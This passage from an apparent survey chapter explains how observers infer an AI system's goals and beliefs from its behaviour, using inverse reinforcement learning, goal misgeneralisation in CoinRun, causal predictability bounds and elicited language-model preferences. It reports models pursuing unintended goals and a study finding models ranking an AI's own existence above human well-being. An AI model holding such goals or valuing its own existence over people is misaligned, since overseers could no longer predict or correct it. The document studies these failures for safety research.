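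| Comparisons of parts of runs, without mistakes | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect judge, who shows only which of two runs is better. A judge who follows the exponential rule makes more mistakes when the runs are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the runs are in value. This works only if the mistakes follow exactly that pattern and the observer sees each comparison often enough to measure their frequency.

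Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer doesn't need to identify the reward if every candidate leads to the same result for her purpose. Nearly all the kinds of evidence they studied are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, with error-free comparisons as the main exception.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, as the milder climate does, the old behaviour may put no limit on the reward that the action now brings. This result assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the situation and the action. If the observer has good reason to think that the controller counts only kilowatt-hours, she can dismiss the version with 15 and 75, but that reason must come from something other than the choices she watched in the old climate.

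### When the observer is wrong about how the system decides

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the system turns its goal into actions. In practice she has to assume a rule, such as "it always picks the best option" or the exponential rule, and that rule will be at least slightly wrong.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the assumed choice rule can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. An observer who assumes perfect choices has no margin for error. An observer who assumes the exponential rule can be wrong about more. If the real system takes the best actions most often and others occasionally, she will still recover a reward under which the right actions are best. To get the whole ranking of policies right, however, she can be wrong only about the choice precision.

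Assuming the wrong precision is tolerable in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they give the observer unlimited evidence and let the scale of the reward vary, so the error only stretches or shrinks the reward. In the two-weight example, the observer had a few days of evidence and two fixed candidates, so she could not offset the error by rescaling the reward, and it made her badly overconfident.

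They also found that the observer must know the exact discount rate and the exact effects of each action to be sure of recovering the correct optimal policies. They assumed that small errors in either would cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward very different from the true one.

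The dawn bonus shows why. An observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.99 will treat plain energy-saving and energy-saving with the bonus as the same goal. If the real rate is 0.98, the controller discounts the later loss of 2,000 to 1,960, not 1,980, and the bonus leaves it with a gain of 20. This cuts the net cost of cooling at night from 45 to 25, which is less than the cost of cooling by day. The two rewards therefore lead to different plans, although the observer couldn't tell them apart and thought she didn't need to. A larger bonus would produce the same effect with a smaller error in the rate.

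Small errors in the observed behaviour can also make different goals hard to tell apart. A controller with a choice precision of 0.1 that prefers cooling by day by only 0.4 kWh will cool by day on 51 per cent of days. One that prefers cooling at night by the same margin will cool by day on 49 per cent of days. A hundred days of choices would be too few to tell these opposite goals apart. This hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's choice, but it would matter a great deal if the stakes rose. For example, if the building grew to a hundred times its size, each controller's slight preference would become a strong one.

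These theorems show that a badly wrong reward can fit the behaviour in the worst case, but not that an observer would usually infer one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that limiting the candidate rewards in advance might remove the troublesome pairs, provided the true reward is still among the candidates. Few people would include a bonus of 2,000 kWh for a cold dawn, for example. Skalse and Abate also describe a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of the decision-maker could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. A better model therefore seems worth having, though nobody can guarantee in advance how much it will help.

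An observer can also be wrong about which options the system had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic for the inference. If the controller couldn't cool at night because a valve had stuck, its daytime cooling is not evidence about its goal.

### An energy-saver or an incompetent energy-waster

Since the observer rarely knows how a system makes decisions, she might try to infer that as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They divide an agent into a reward, R, and a *planner*, p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the observed policy π:

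p(R) = π

For any reward whatever, some planner satisfies this equation. The controller that always chooses the plan with the lowest energy use could be any of the following:

| What it is after | How it turns this into actions |
|---|---|
| Using as little energy as possible | Picks the best option for its aim |
| Using as much energy as possible | Picks the worst option for its aim |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever its aim |
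| Doing exactly what it does | Picks the best option for its aim |
| Avoiding exactly what it does | Picks the worst option for its aim |

The energy-waster in the second row wants to use 45 kWh and reliably chooses 35. In general, if a planner p with reward R fits the behaviour, so does the reverse of p with reward −R, because the two reversals cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as most people would suggest, doesn't rule out silly ones like the energy-waster. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

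1. Any pair that fits yields the behaviour in one short extra step, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The pairs in the last three rows of the table consist of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. They are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Turning the energy-saver into the energy-waster takes two minus signs, so these two are about equally simple.
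4. For a human being, the pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the behaviour requires, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which these small operations are short to write. Someone could design a language that makes any given pair look simple, but they would be choosing the answer in advance. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

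Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of somebody's planner would have to include the exact size of every such bias. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so any account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

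This step is much weaker for a cooling controller. The shortest description of what the controller does may well be "compare the options and take the one that uses least energy". If so, the sensible explanation is as simple as any of the others, but it is still no simpler than the energy-waster explanation.

### What can break the tie

Watching the system in more environments was enough to distinguish the energy-saver, the bill-saver and the meter-minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works for ambiguities of that kind, and cite a proof by Amin and Singh that an observer who sees a perfectly rational agent in a rich enough range of environments can identify its reward up to scale and a constant. But watching more environments can't distinguish the energy-saver from the energy-waster, which wants the opposite but always acts against what it wants, and so behaves the same way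 in every environment.

To rule out the opposite goal, the observer has to assume something about how rational the system is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others make mistakes. An observer using the exponential rule makes a normative assumption by requiring the choice precision to be positive. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues drops that requirement, so it would give "save energy" and "waste energy" the same score.

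How a machine was trained can give some support to the assumption that it plans well. If engineers kept the versions of a controller that used less energy, they might have ended up with one that seeks low energy use and plans well. In principle, they could have ended up with one that seeks high energy use and plans so perversely that it achieves the opposite, but it is hard to see how training would make a controller fail at its goal so consistently. The training history makes this second controller implausible. It doesn't help distinguish a controller that seeks low energy use from one that seeks a low meter reading, since both would have done equally well in training.

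Examining a system's internal workings can also help distinguish between possible goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is even stronger. She stays in. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging her chances from his confidence. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her algorithm would see whether it calculates her odds from the cards and stays in when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's confidence and stays in when they are bad. But the reader would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, which is difficult to establish in a brain or a neural network.

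An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour may not need to know which of several possible goals the agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so she can predict it perfectly even though she can't tell what it wants. That is a serious problem for their intended use, a machine that works out what people want and then acts on it, because helping someone get −R when they want R would be about as harmful as possible. It's a much smaller problem for prediction, since the energy-saver and the energy-waster will do the same thing tomorrow.

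This ambiguity becomes a problem for prediction when only the reward or only the planner changes. Suppose the building's owner keeps the controller's reward but gives it a better planner. If the controller's goal was to save energy, it will now save more. If its goal was to waste energy but it always chose wrongly, it will start to waste energy, and the bill will rise sharply. An observer therefore needs to know more to predict what a system will do after an upgrade than to predict what the unchanged system will do next week.

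The observer can also make some predictions without choosing between the ordinary rival explanations. She can't tell the energy-saver from the bill-saver under a flat tariff, but she can predict that both will cool by day at any other flat price. She can also predict that neither will cool both by day and by night, since that would use more energy (80 kWh) and cost more under every tariff with positive prices. Bellot and colleagues take this approach, ruling out a decision only when it is incompatible with every explanation that fits the evidence. How much the observer can predict this way depends on whether the remaining explanations agree about the situation she is worried about.

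### The agent that ignored the coin

Goals that fit the same behaviour can lead to very different predictions. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

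The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put it in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in the new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal that its training never specified. They contrast this with a failure of capability, such as running into an enemy or getting stuck. To define the difference precisely, they compare how likely the agent's path through the new level would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following some fixed policy without a goal. If the path is more likely under the goal explanation and the score is still low, they count it as goal misgeneralisation.

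The goals "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" would all have produced the same score on every training level, just as saving energy and saving money led to the same plan under the flat tariff. The researchers had to run further experiments before they could conclude that "go right" described the agents better than "go to the wall at the end". An observer who knew the design objective but had seen only the training levels would have predicted that the agents would go to the coin wherever it was.

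Other games gave similar results. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear in a wider area during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable guide. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and few observers could have predicted which it would follow.

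In a fourth game, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test reversed that ratio, and the agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests. Outwardly, this looks much like GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to pick up useless keys.

Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of one agent can learn different goals. Their agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to a location, while the actor had learned to move in a particular direction. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates could therefore have mispredicted the agent's moves.

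A more capable agent wouldn't necessarily do better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. Improving its world model should reduce its mistakes, but if its reward model is wrong, it will also pursue the wrong thing more effectively. A CoinRun agent that got better at dodging enemies would reach the end of the level more often but be no more likely to collect the coin.

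It is harder to establish whether large language models fail in this way. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues repeat a conjecture that it may have learned to be informative, when its training was meant to make it helpful within limits. They call the example speculative, and a fault in the rewards would produce the same answers.

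In the games, the failure has been fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE, which trained with the coin always at the right and then kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about reward in those levels. According to the paper, ACE learned to go for the coin.

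A more general remedy is to change the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average score. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right, and collects the coin in all the other levels, averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training does little to correct it. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score, and on that one level the agent's regret is the full 10 points. Training that minimises the largest regret would therefore concentrate on that level, where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

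*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist under training that comes close to the highest average score, but not under training that minimises the largest expected regret. In tests on simple grid worlds, the usual method of training on randomly varied levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret. These methods also need at least one level where the goals lead to different scores. If every level that the training can generate has its coin at the right-hand end, the agent that seeks the coin and the agent that runs right both have zero regret.

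## How far behaviour in one environment predicts behaviour in another

An observer who knows a system's goal can still predict its behaviour wrongly if the system has false beliefs, as the cooling controller did about its blinds. Even a system that is right about everything it has experienced can be hard to predict after a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the situations where people observed it and those where they must predict its behaviour. Its experience may not be enough to determine what would happen in new situations.

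Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict when she knows a system's utility function and has a long record of its choices and their results, but can't see its world model.

### Causal models and grounded agents

They represent a world model as a *structural causal model*, which lists the relevant variables and gives a rule for computing each one from other variables and hidden factors. An *intervention* replaces the rule for one variable, in the simplest case with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules alone. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example that seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine isn't.

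The same difference matters in the office building. Suppose the staff usually keep the blinds down but raise them on overcast days. If the landlord fixes the blinds down permanently, there will be overcast days with the blinds down, and the observer has no record of such days. She can't assume they will be like the days she has seen.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct there. For every decision, its world model must give each combination of results the same probability as the real environment does. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for a system that learned through extensive trial and error in that environment, but it doesn't determine the agent's beliefs about interventions it has never seen.

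Suppose the agent now learns of a shift and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world model. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the first's expected utility minus the second's, according to the agent's model of the new situation. Bellot and colleagues scale utility from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive under every world model that fits the record, the observer can rule out the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new situation, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

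### Two world models for the same patients

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1. It wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0? | Recovers with treatment 1? |
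|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 helps 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 per cent. Among patients whose blood pressure is 1, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half. The AI is grounded, so it gets all these figures right.

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The obvious forecast is treatment 1, since it did better overall and better still among patients with a blood pressure of 1. But Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table above and disagree about what the drug will do:

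| Type | First model, treatment 0 | First model, treatment 1 | Second model, treatment 0 | Second model, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1.

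The observer can work out how far any such disagreement could go:

1. In her record, 40 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, and the drug changes nothing for them. With treatment 1 they all recover, which is 0.4 of all patients. With treatment 0 half of them do, which is 0.2.
2. The AI could believe anything about the remaining 60 per cent, from none of them recovering to all of them.
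3. So it must expect between 0.4 and 1.0 of all patients to recover with treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 with treatment 0.
4. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is smallest when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.
5. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is smallest in the opposite case, which gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the first of these figures is above zero, and treatment 1 only if the second is. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either, and the AI isn't even weakly predictable. But she now knows that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is between −0.4 and 0.8, when it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1.

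### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this calculation to any number of decisions and to cases where the agent sees some information, *c*, before it decides, such as the patient's age. The intervention sets some variable to the value *z*. For each decision *d*, the record gives three numbers: s_d is the share of cases in which both *c* and *z* held, u_d is the share in which *z* didn't hold, and m_d is the average utility when both *c* and *z* held. The lowest and highest expected utilities that a grounded agent could believe in are

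low(d) = m_d × s_d / (s_d + u_d)

high(d) = (m_d × s_d + u_d) / (s_d + u_d)

The observer can rule out a decision *d*′ if and only if, for some other decision *d*,

low(d) − high(d′) > 0

The worst that the agent could expect from *d* must be better than the best it could expect from *d*′. In the cases counted by u_d, *z* didn't hold, so the record doesn't show what effect it would have had. The lower figure applies if those cases would all turn out as badly as possible, and the upper figure applies if they would all turn out as well as possible. If the agent sees nothing before it decides, the denominator of each fraction equals 1, and the formulas reduce to the sums in the medical example.

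Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can build two world models that both fit the record of the system's behaviour but favour opposite decisions. No analysis of that record can then determine which decision the system will make unless the observer adds an assumption.

If the decision doesn't affect *z* and the agent sees nothing beforehand, the condition becomes

share of cases in which *z* held × (1 + difference in average utility when *z* held) > 1

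The difference can't be more than 1, so the observer can rule something out only if *z* held in more than half of the recorded cases. In the medical example it held in 40 per cent, so she couldn't have ruled anything out even if treatment 1 had cured every one of those patients and treatment 0 had cured none.

The cooling controller gives a case where the theorem does rule something out. Suppose *w* is 5 and no day can cost more than 100, and score each day as 1 minus its cost divided by 100. On days with the blinds down, plan A costs 40 on average, plan B costs 55 and plan C costs 50, so they score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50. The landlord is about to fix the blinds down for good. The forecast depends on how often they were down in the record:

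| Blinds down in the record | Lowest for A | Highest for B | Highest for C | What the observer can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of days | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Nothing |
| 90% of days | 0.54 | 0.505 | 0.55 | B |
| 95% of days | 0.57 | 0.478 | 0.525 | B and C |

At 90 per cent the controller is weakly predictable, and at 95 per cent it is strongly predictable and will choose plan A. The calculation needs results for every plan, so the controller must have tried all three often enough. Luo and colleagues' controller would eventually do this because it chose at random 5 per cent of the time. A controller that had only ever picked plan A would provide no results for the other two plans.

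The bounds also assume unlimited data and a world model without feedback loops. A controller that keeps adjusting its setting in response to the temperature it has just changed creates such a loop. Treating a whole day as a single decision avoids the problem here, but it wouldn't suit every system.

### What narrows the bounds and what widens them

Records from several environments can help. Suppose the landlord will fix the blinds down and fit springs that keep the doors shut. In the ordinary record, the blinds were down and the doors shut on only 60 per cent of days, too few to rule out any plan. In another year, the blinds were stuck down and the staff shut the doors on 95 per cent of days. If the controller was grounded in that year too, and the plans cost the same on days with the doors shut, the observer can rule out B and C. She can also combine the lowest figure for one plan from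 one record with the highest figure for another plan from a different record. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding a record never makes the bounds worse.

Knowledge of causes can help even more. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, they could infer that patients on the second drug would recover as often as those whose blood pressure was already 1, which is all of them with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. The observer could then rule out the AI choosing treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption also tightens the bounds. The AI must share the assumption because it acts on its own beliefs.

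Other changes to the medical example make the forecast worse:

| What the observer can assume | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the AI's beliefs are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a goal that only correlates with recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
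| No drug, but 90 per cent of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any event in the original environment may differ from the true one by at most 0.1. Bellot and colleagues found these two figures by trying random sets of beliefs within that limit, so the true minimums may be a little lower. Moving 0.1 of probability in the most damaging direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9.

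The third row concerns an AI that has learned its own standard of health instead of the measured one. The observer assumes that at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by the measurement also count as recovered by the AI's standard. She assumes nothing about the other patients, so the AI may count any of them as successes. If she couldn't assume any link between the two standards, both figures would fall to −1. The link needs to hold only where she has watched the AI, because the bounds already allow for it to fail elsewhere.

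The fourth row describes a move to older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a blood pressure value of 1, and the figures apply to those patients. The new proportion alone doesn't determine how they respond to treatment, because whatever raised their blood pressure may also have changed which kinds of patient have high blood pressure. These bounds aren't exact, so the AI could be more predictable than they suggest.

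In the last row, the AI knows only that something has affected blood pressure, and the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The AI might believe that the change has switched everyone's blood pressure, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and that switching makes treatment 1 fail for everybody and treatment 0 work for everybody. These beliefs are consistent with the record, because the observer has seen each patient at only one blood pressure. A warning such as "conditions may be different here" therefore makes an AI less predictable than a precise description of what has changed does.

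A system is also harder to predict if it doesn't always maximise its utility. Suppose it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than some margin. The observer can then rule out the worse decision d′ only if low(d) − high(d′) exceeds that margin. With the blinds down on 95 per cent of recorded days, plan A is sure to beat plan C by at least 0.045 and plan B by at least about 0.09. If the controller ignores differences smaller than 0.05, the observer can still rule out plan B but not plan C. A controller that follows the exponential rule has some chance of choosing any plan, so an observer could only show that a plan is unlikely.

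The bounds cover every world model that fits the record, so a smallest gap of −0.4 means only that the AI could prefer treatment 0. An observer could instead give each world model a prior and calculate a probability for each treatment, as she did with the controller's trade-off weight. Her forecast would then depend on those priors, and she might never be able to correct them from the record. I expect most people would accept that risk for an ordinary forecast, but a guarantee that an AI will never take a dangerous action needs bounds that cover every world model that fits the record.

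### Fairness and harm in the agent's own model

An observer may also want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Both beliefs can involve *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would have happened to the same person if something had been different.

Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair to someone if the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another sex or race. Suppose 70 per cent of the patients in one group recover. The AI could believe that all of them would have recovered if they had belonged to the other group, or that none would, so the change in the recovery rate could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. In general, if the group's average utility is *m*, the difference lies between −*m* and 1 − *m*.

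This range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that an AI believes it is being unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so behaviour can't show that the AI believes it is close to fair. Data on the other group don't help, because its members may differ in other ways. Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which is the difference that changing a person's group would make to the result if everything else stayed fixed. Their limits on that difference also always include zero.

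Harm is easier to determine. By their definition, a treatment harms a patient if it fails and the alternative would have worked. In the original environment, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so at least 20 per cent would recover with treatment 1 but not with treatment 0. That figure rises to a maximum of 60 per cent if the two treatments never work for the same patient. A grounded AI that gives everyone treatment 0 must therefore believe that it is harming between 20 and 60 per cent of them, compared with giving treatment 1.

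If E_d is the share of patients who recover with the chosen treatment and E_0 the share who would recover with the alternative, the limits are

max(0, E_0 − E_d) ≤ harm ≤ min(E_0, 1 − E_d)

The paper prints a different formula, which doesn't match its own definition. If both treatments always worked, neither could harm anyone, but the printed lower limit would be 1. The printed formula gives the limits for the share of patients for whom both treatments work. Correcting it doesn't change the general point. The observer knows how often each treatment works across the same population, and this limits the number of patients for whom one treatment could fail and the other work. She has no matching figure for how members of one group would have fared in the other.

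### Recovering a world model from choices

Other researchers have proved results that seem to support the opposite conclusion, because they show how to recover an agent's world model from its behaviour. These proofs assume that the agent's goal is already known, whereas inverse planning infers it.

The method relies on finding the point at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose the observer can give the blood-pressure drug to a random fraction *q* of patients. She tells the AI what *q* is but not who has taken the drug, and it has to choose one treatment for everybody. Without the drug, treatment 1 is better by 0.2. Let *G* be the gap that the AI expects in favour of treatment 1 when everyone takes the drug. In the mixed group it expects a gap of

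(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × G

For an AI with the second world model, *G* is −0.4. The gap reaches zero at *q* = 1/3, so the AI switches to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients take the drug. If the observer sees the switch at 1/3, she can solve for *G* and get −0.4. An AI with the first model, for which *G* is 0.6, never switches. She can infer from this that *G* isn't negative, but to measure it she would have to mix the drug with some other change that favours treatment 0.

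Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this method into a general theorem. They consider simple changes to an environment, such as fixing a variable, swapping its values or hiding some of the agent's inputs, and random mixtures of those changes. If an observer knows the utility function and sees an agent's best decision under every such mixture, she can almost always reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in her reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall, and she may miss some weak causes.

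The exceptions are variables that never affect which decision is best. Suppose a variable changes how much a treatment's results differ between patients but not their average. An agent that cares only about the average will choose the same treatment whatever it believes about that variable, so we can't infer that belief from its choices.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. It applies to diagnosing a patient from a scan, because the diagnosis doesn't change the disease, but not to the cooling controller, whose settings change the temperature.

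*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that change their environment. An observer keeps the environment the same but varies the goal, giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watching which one it pursues. For example, she might tell a robot to push a stiff door 100 times and aim for it to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is below 30 and "at most *k*" when *k* is above 30, it is acting as if each push has about a 30 per cent chance of opening the door.

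Longer goals reveal more. If *p* is the true probability of some result, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then

error in the recovered probability ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a result has a probability of 0.3 and the goals have 101 steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent, and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal a fairly accurate world model, provided it can handle long goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the figure recovered from a perfect agent could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true value. An agent can do well at most goals without knowing about rare accidents, and these accidents may be what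 the observer is most worried about.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent competent only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. Their main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole environment, can get from any situation to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, randomness, and agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

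### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The results don't conflict, because each set assumes a different kind of evidence and expects the agent to be competent in different places.

| | Bellot and colleagues | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Choices and results in one or a few environments | Choices under every mixture of simple changes | Choices for many goals in one environment |
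| Where the agent must be competent | The environments where she watched it | All the changed environments | That environment, for goals up to a certain length |
| What she learns | Limits on what it will prefer after a shift | Its causal model of whatever affects its utility | How likely it takes each result of an action to be |

In the medical example, the observer had never seen the AI choose a treatment for patients on the second drug, and she could have learned which treatment it preferred from that one observation. Richens and Everitt consider an observer who has that observation and many more like it. The bounds narrow as she observes the AI in more environments, and with enough of them she can reconstruct the AI's world model. Bellot and colleagues cite these recovery results as a reason to think that a capable agent has a world model at all.

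The 2025 theorem needs only a single environment because its main version excludes what made the medical example hard. The agent sees everything, so there are no hidden types of patient, and it can reach every situation, so no combination of patient and blood pressure goes untested. However, the observer recovers a description of that environment only. If someone replaces the stiff door, the robot's old choices don't show what it believes about the new one.

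I think the competence assumption limits how much the recovery results can help with safety. If an observer knows how a new environment works and can assume that the agent will do well in it, she can work out the best decision herself and predict that the agent will make it, without recovering anything. She worries about cases where the agent might have false beliefs and do badly. In those cases, she can still use switch points to find out what the agent believes, but the theorems no longer guarantee that those beliefs are close to the truth.

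She also has to present the agent with all those altered environments. This may be easy in a simulation. With a language model, it may be enough to describe each environment and ask what the model would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis, because what an AI system says it would do may not match what it does.

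## Whether inferred preferences predict what language models do

Suppose the building's owner puts a language model in charge of the cooling. Each morning the model reads how much energy plans A, B and C would use and how far each would let the rooms overheat, and it replies with the letter of the plan it chooses. The observer could infer its trade-off weight from the plans it picks, as she did with the old controller. She could also ask it questions, such as whether it would prefer a day that uses 40 kWh and never gets too warm or a day that uses 20 kWh and leaves the rooms too warm by 6 degree-hours. These are the outcomes of plans A and C, so a model that prefers the 40 kWh day answers as though *w* were above 10/3.

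An *elicited preference* is one measured by asking a model to choose between described outcomes. Asking takes little effort, and it works for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. But the answers help with forecasting only if a model that answers as though *w* were 5 also runs the plant as though *w* were 5. Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models are this consistent, and most of the results are discouraging.

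### Turning answers into a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a method that later studies have reused:

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.
2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and allow only the answers "A" and "B".
3. Ask again with the two outcomes in the opposite order, and count how often each one wins. A model that always answers "A" will then show no preference between them.
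4. Find the utilities that best explain the counts.
5. Use those utilities to predict choices that played no part in step 4.

Step 4 allows for inconsistent answers. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and the chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, an outcome whose average is higher by 1 wins 76 per cent of the time, and one whose average is higher by 2 wins 92 per cent of the time. This does much the same job as the exponential rule, except that every outcome has its own spread instead of sharing one choice precision.

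A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used a program that picks the most informative pairs to ask about. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios, few enough to ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that the larger ones gave more decisive and consistent answers. They checked for circular preferences, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' answers were circular for fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have acquired value systems, including some alarming values, such as ranking an AI's own existence above human well-being.

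This is good evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently. But all of it comes from one kind of question, and step 5 only uses some answers to predict others. A model could be very consistent in choosing which of two sentences describes the better world without ever acting on those choices.

### Whether a model works harder for what it prefers

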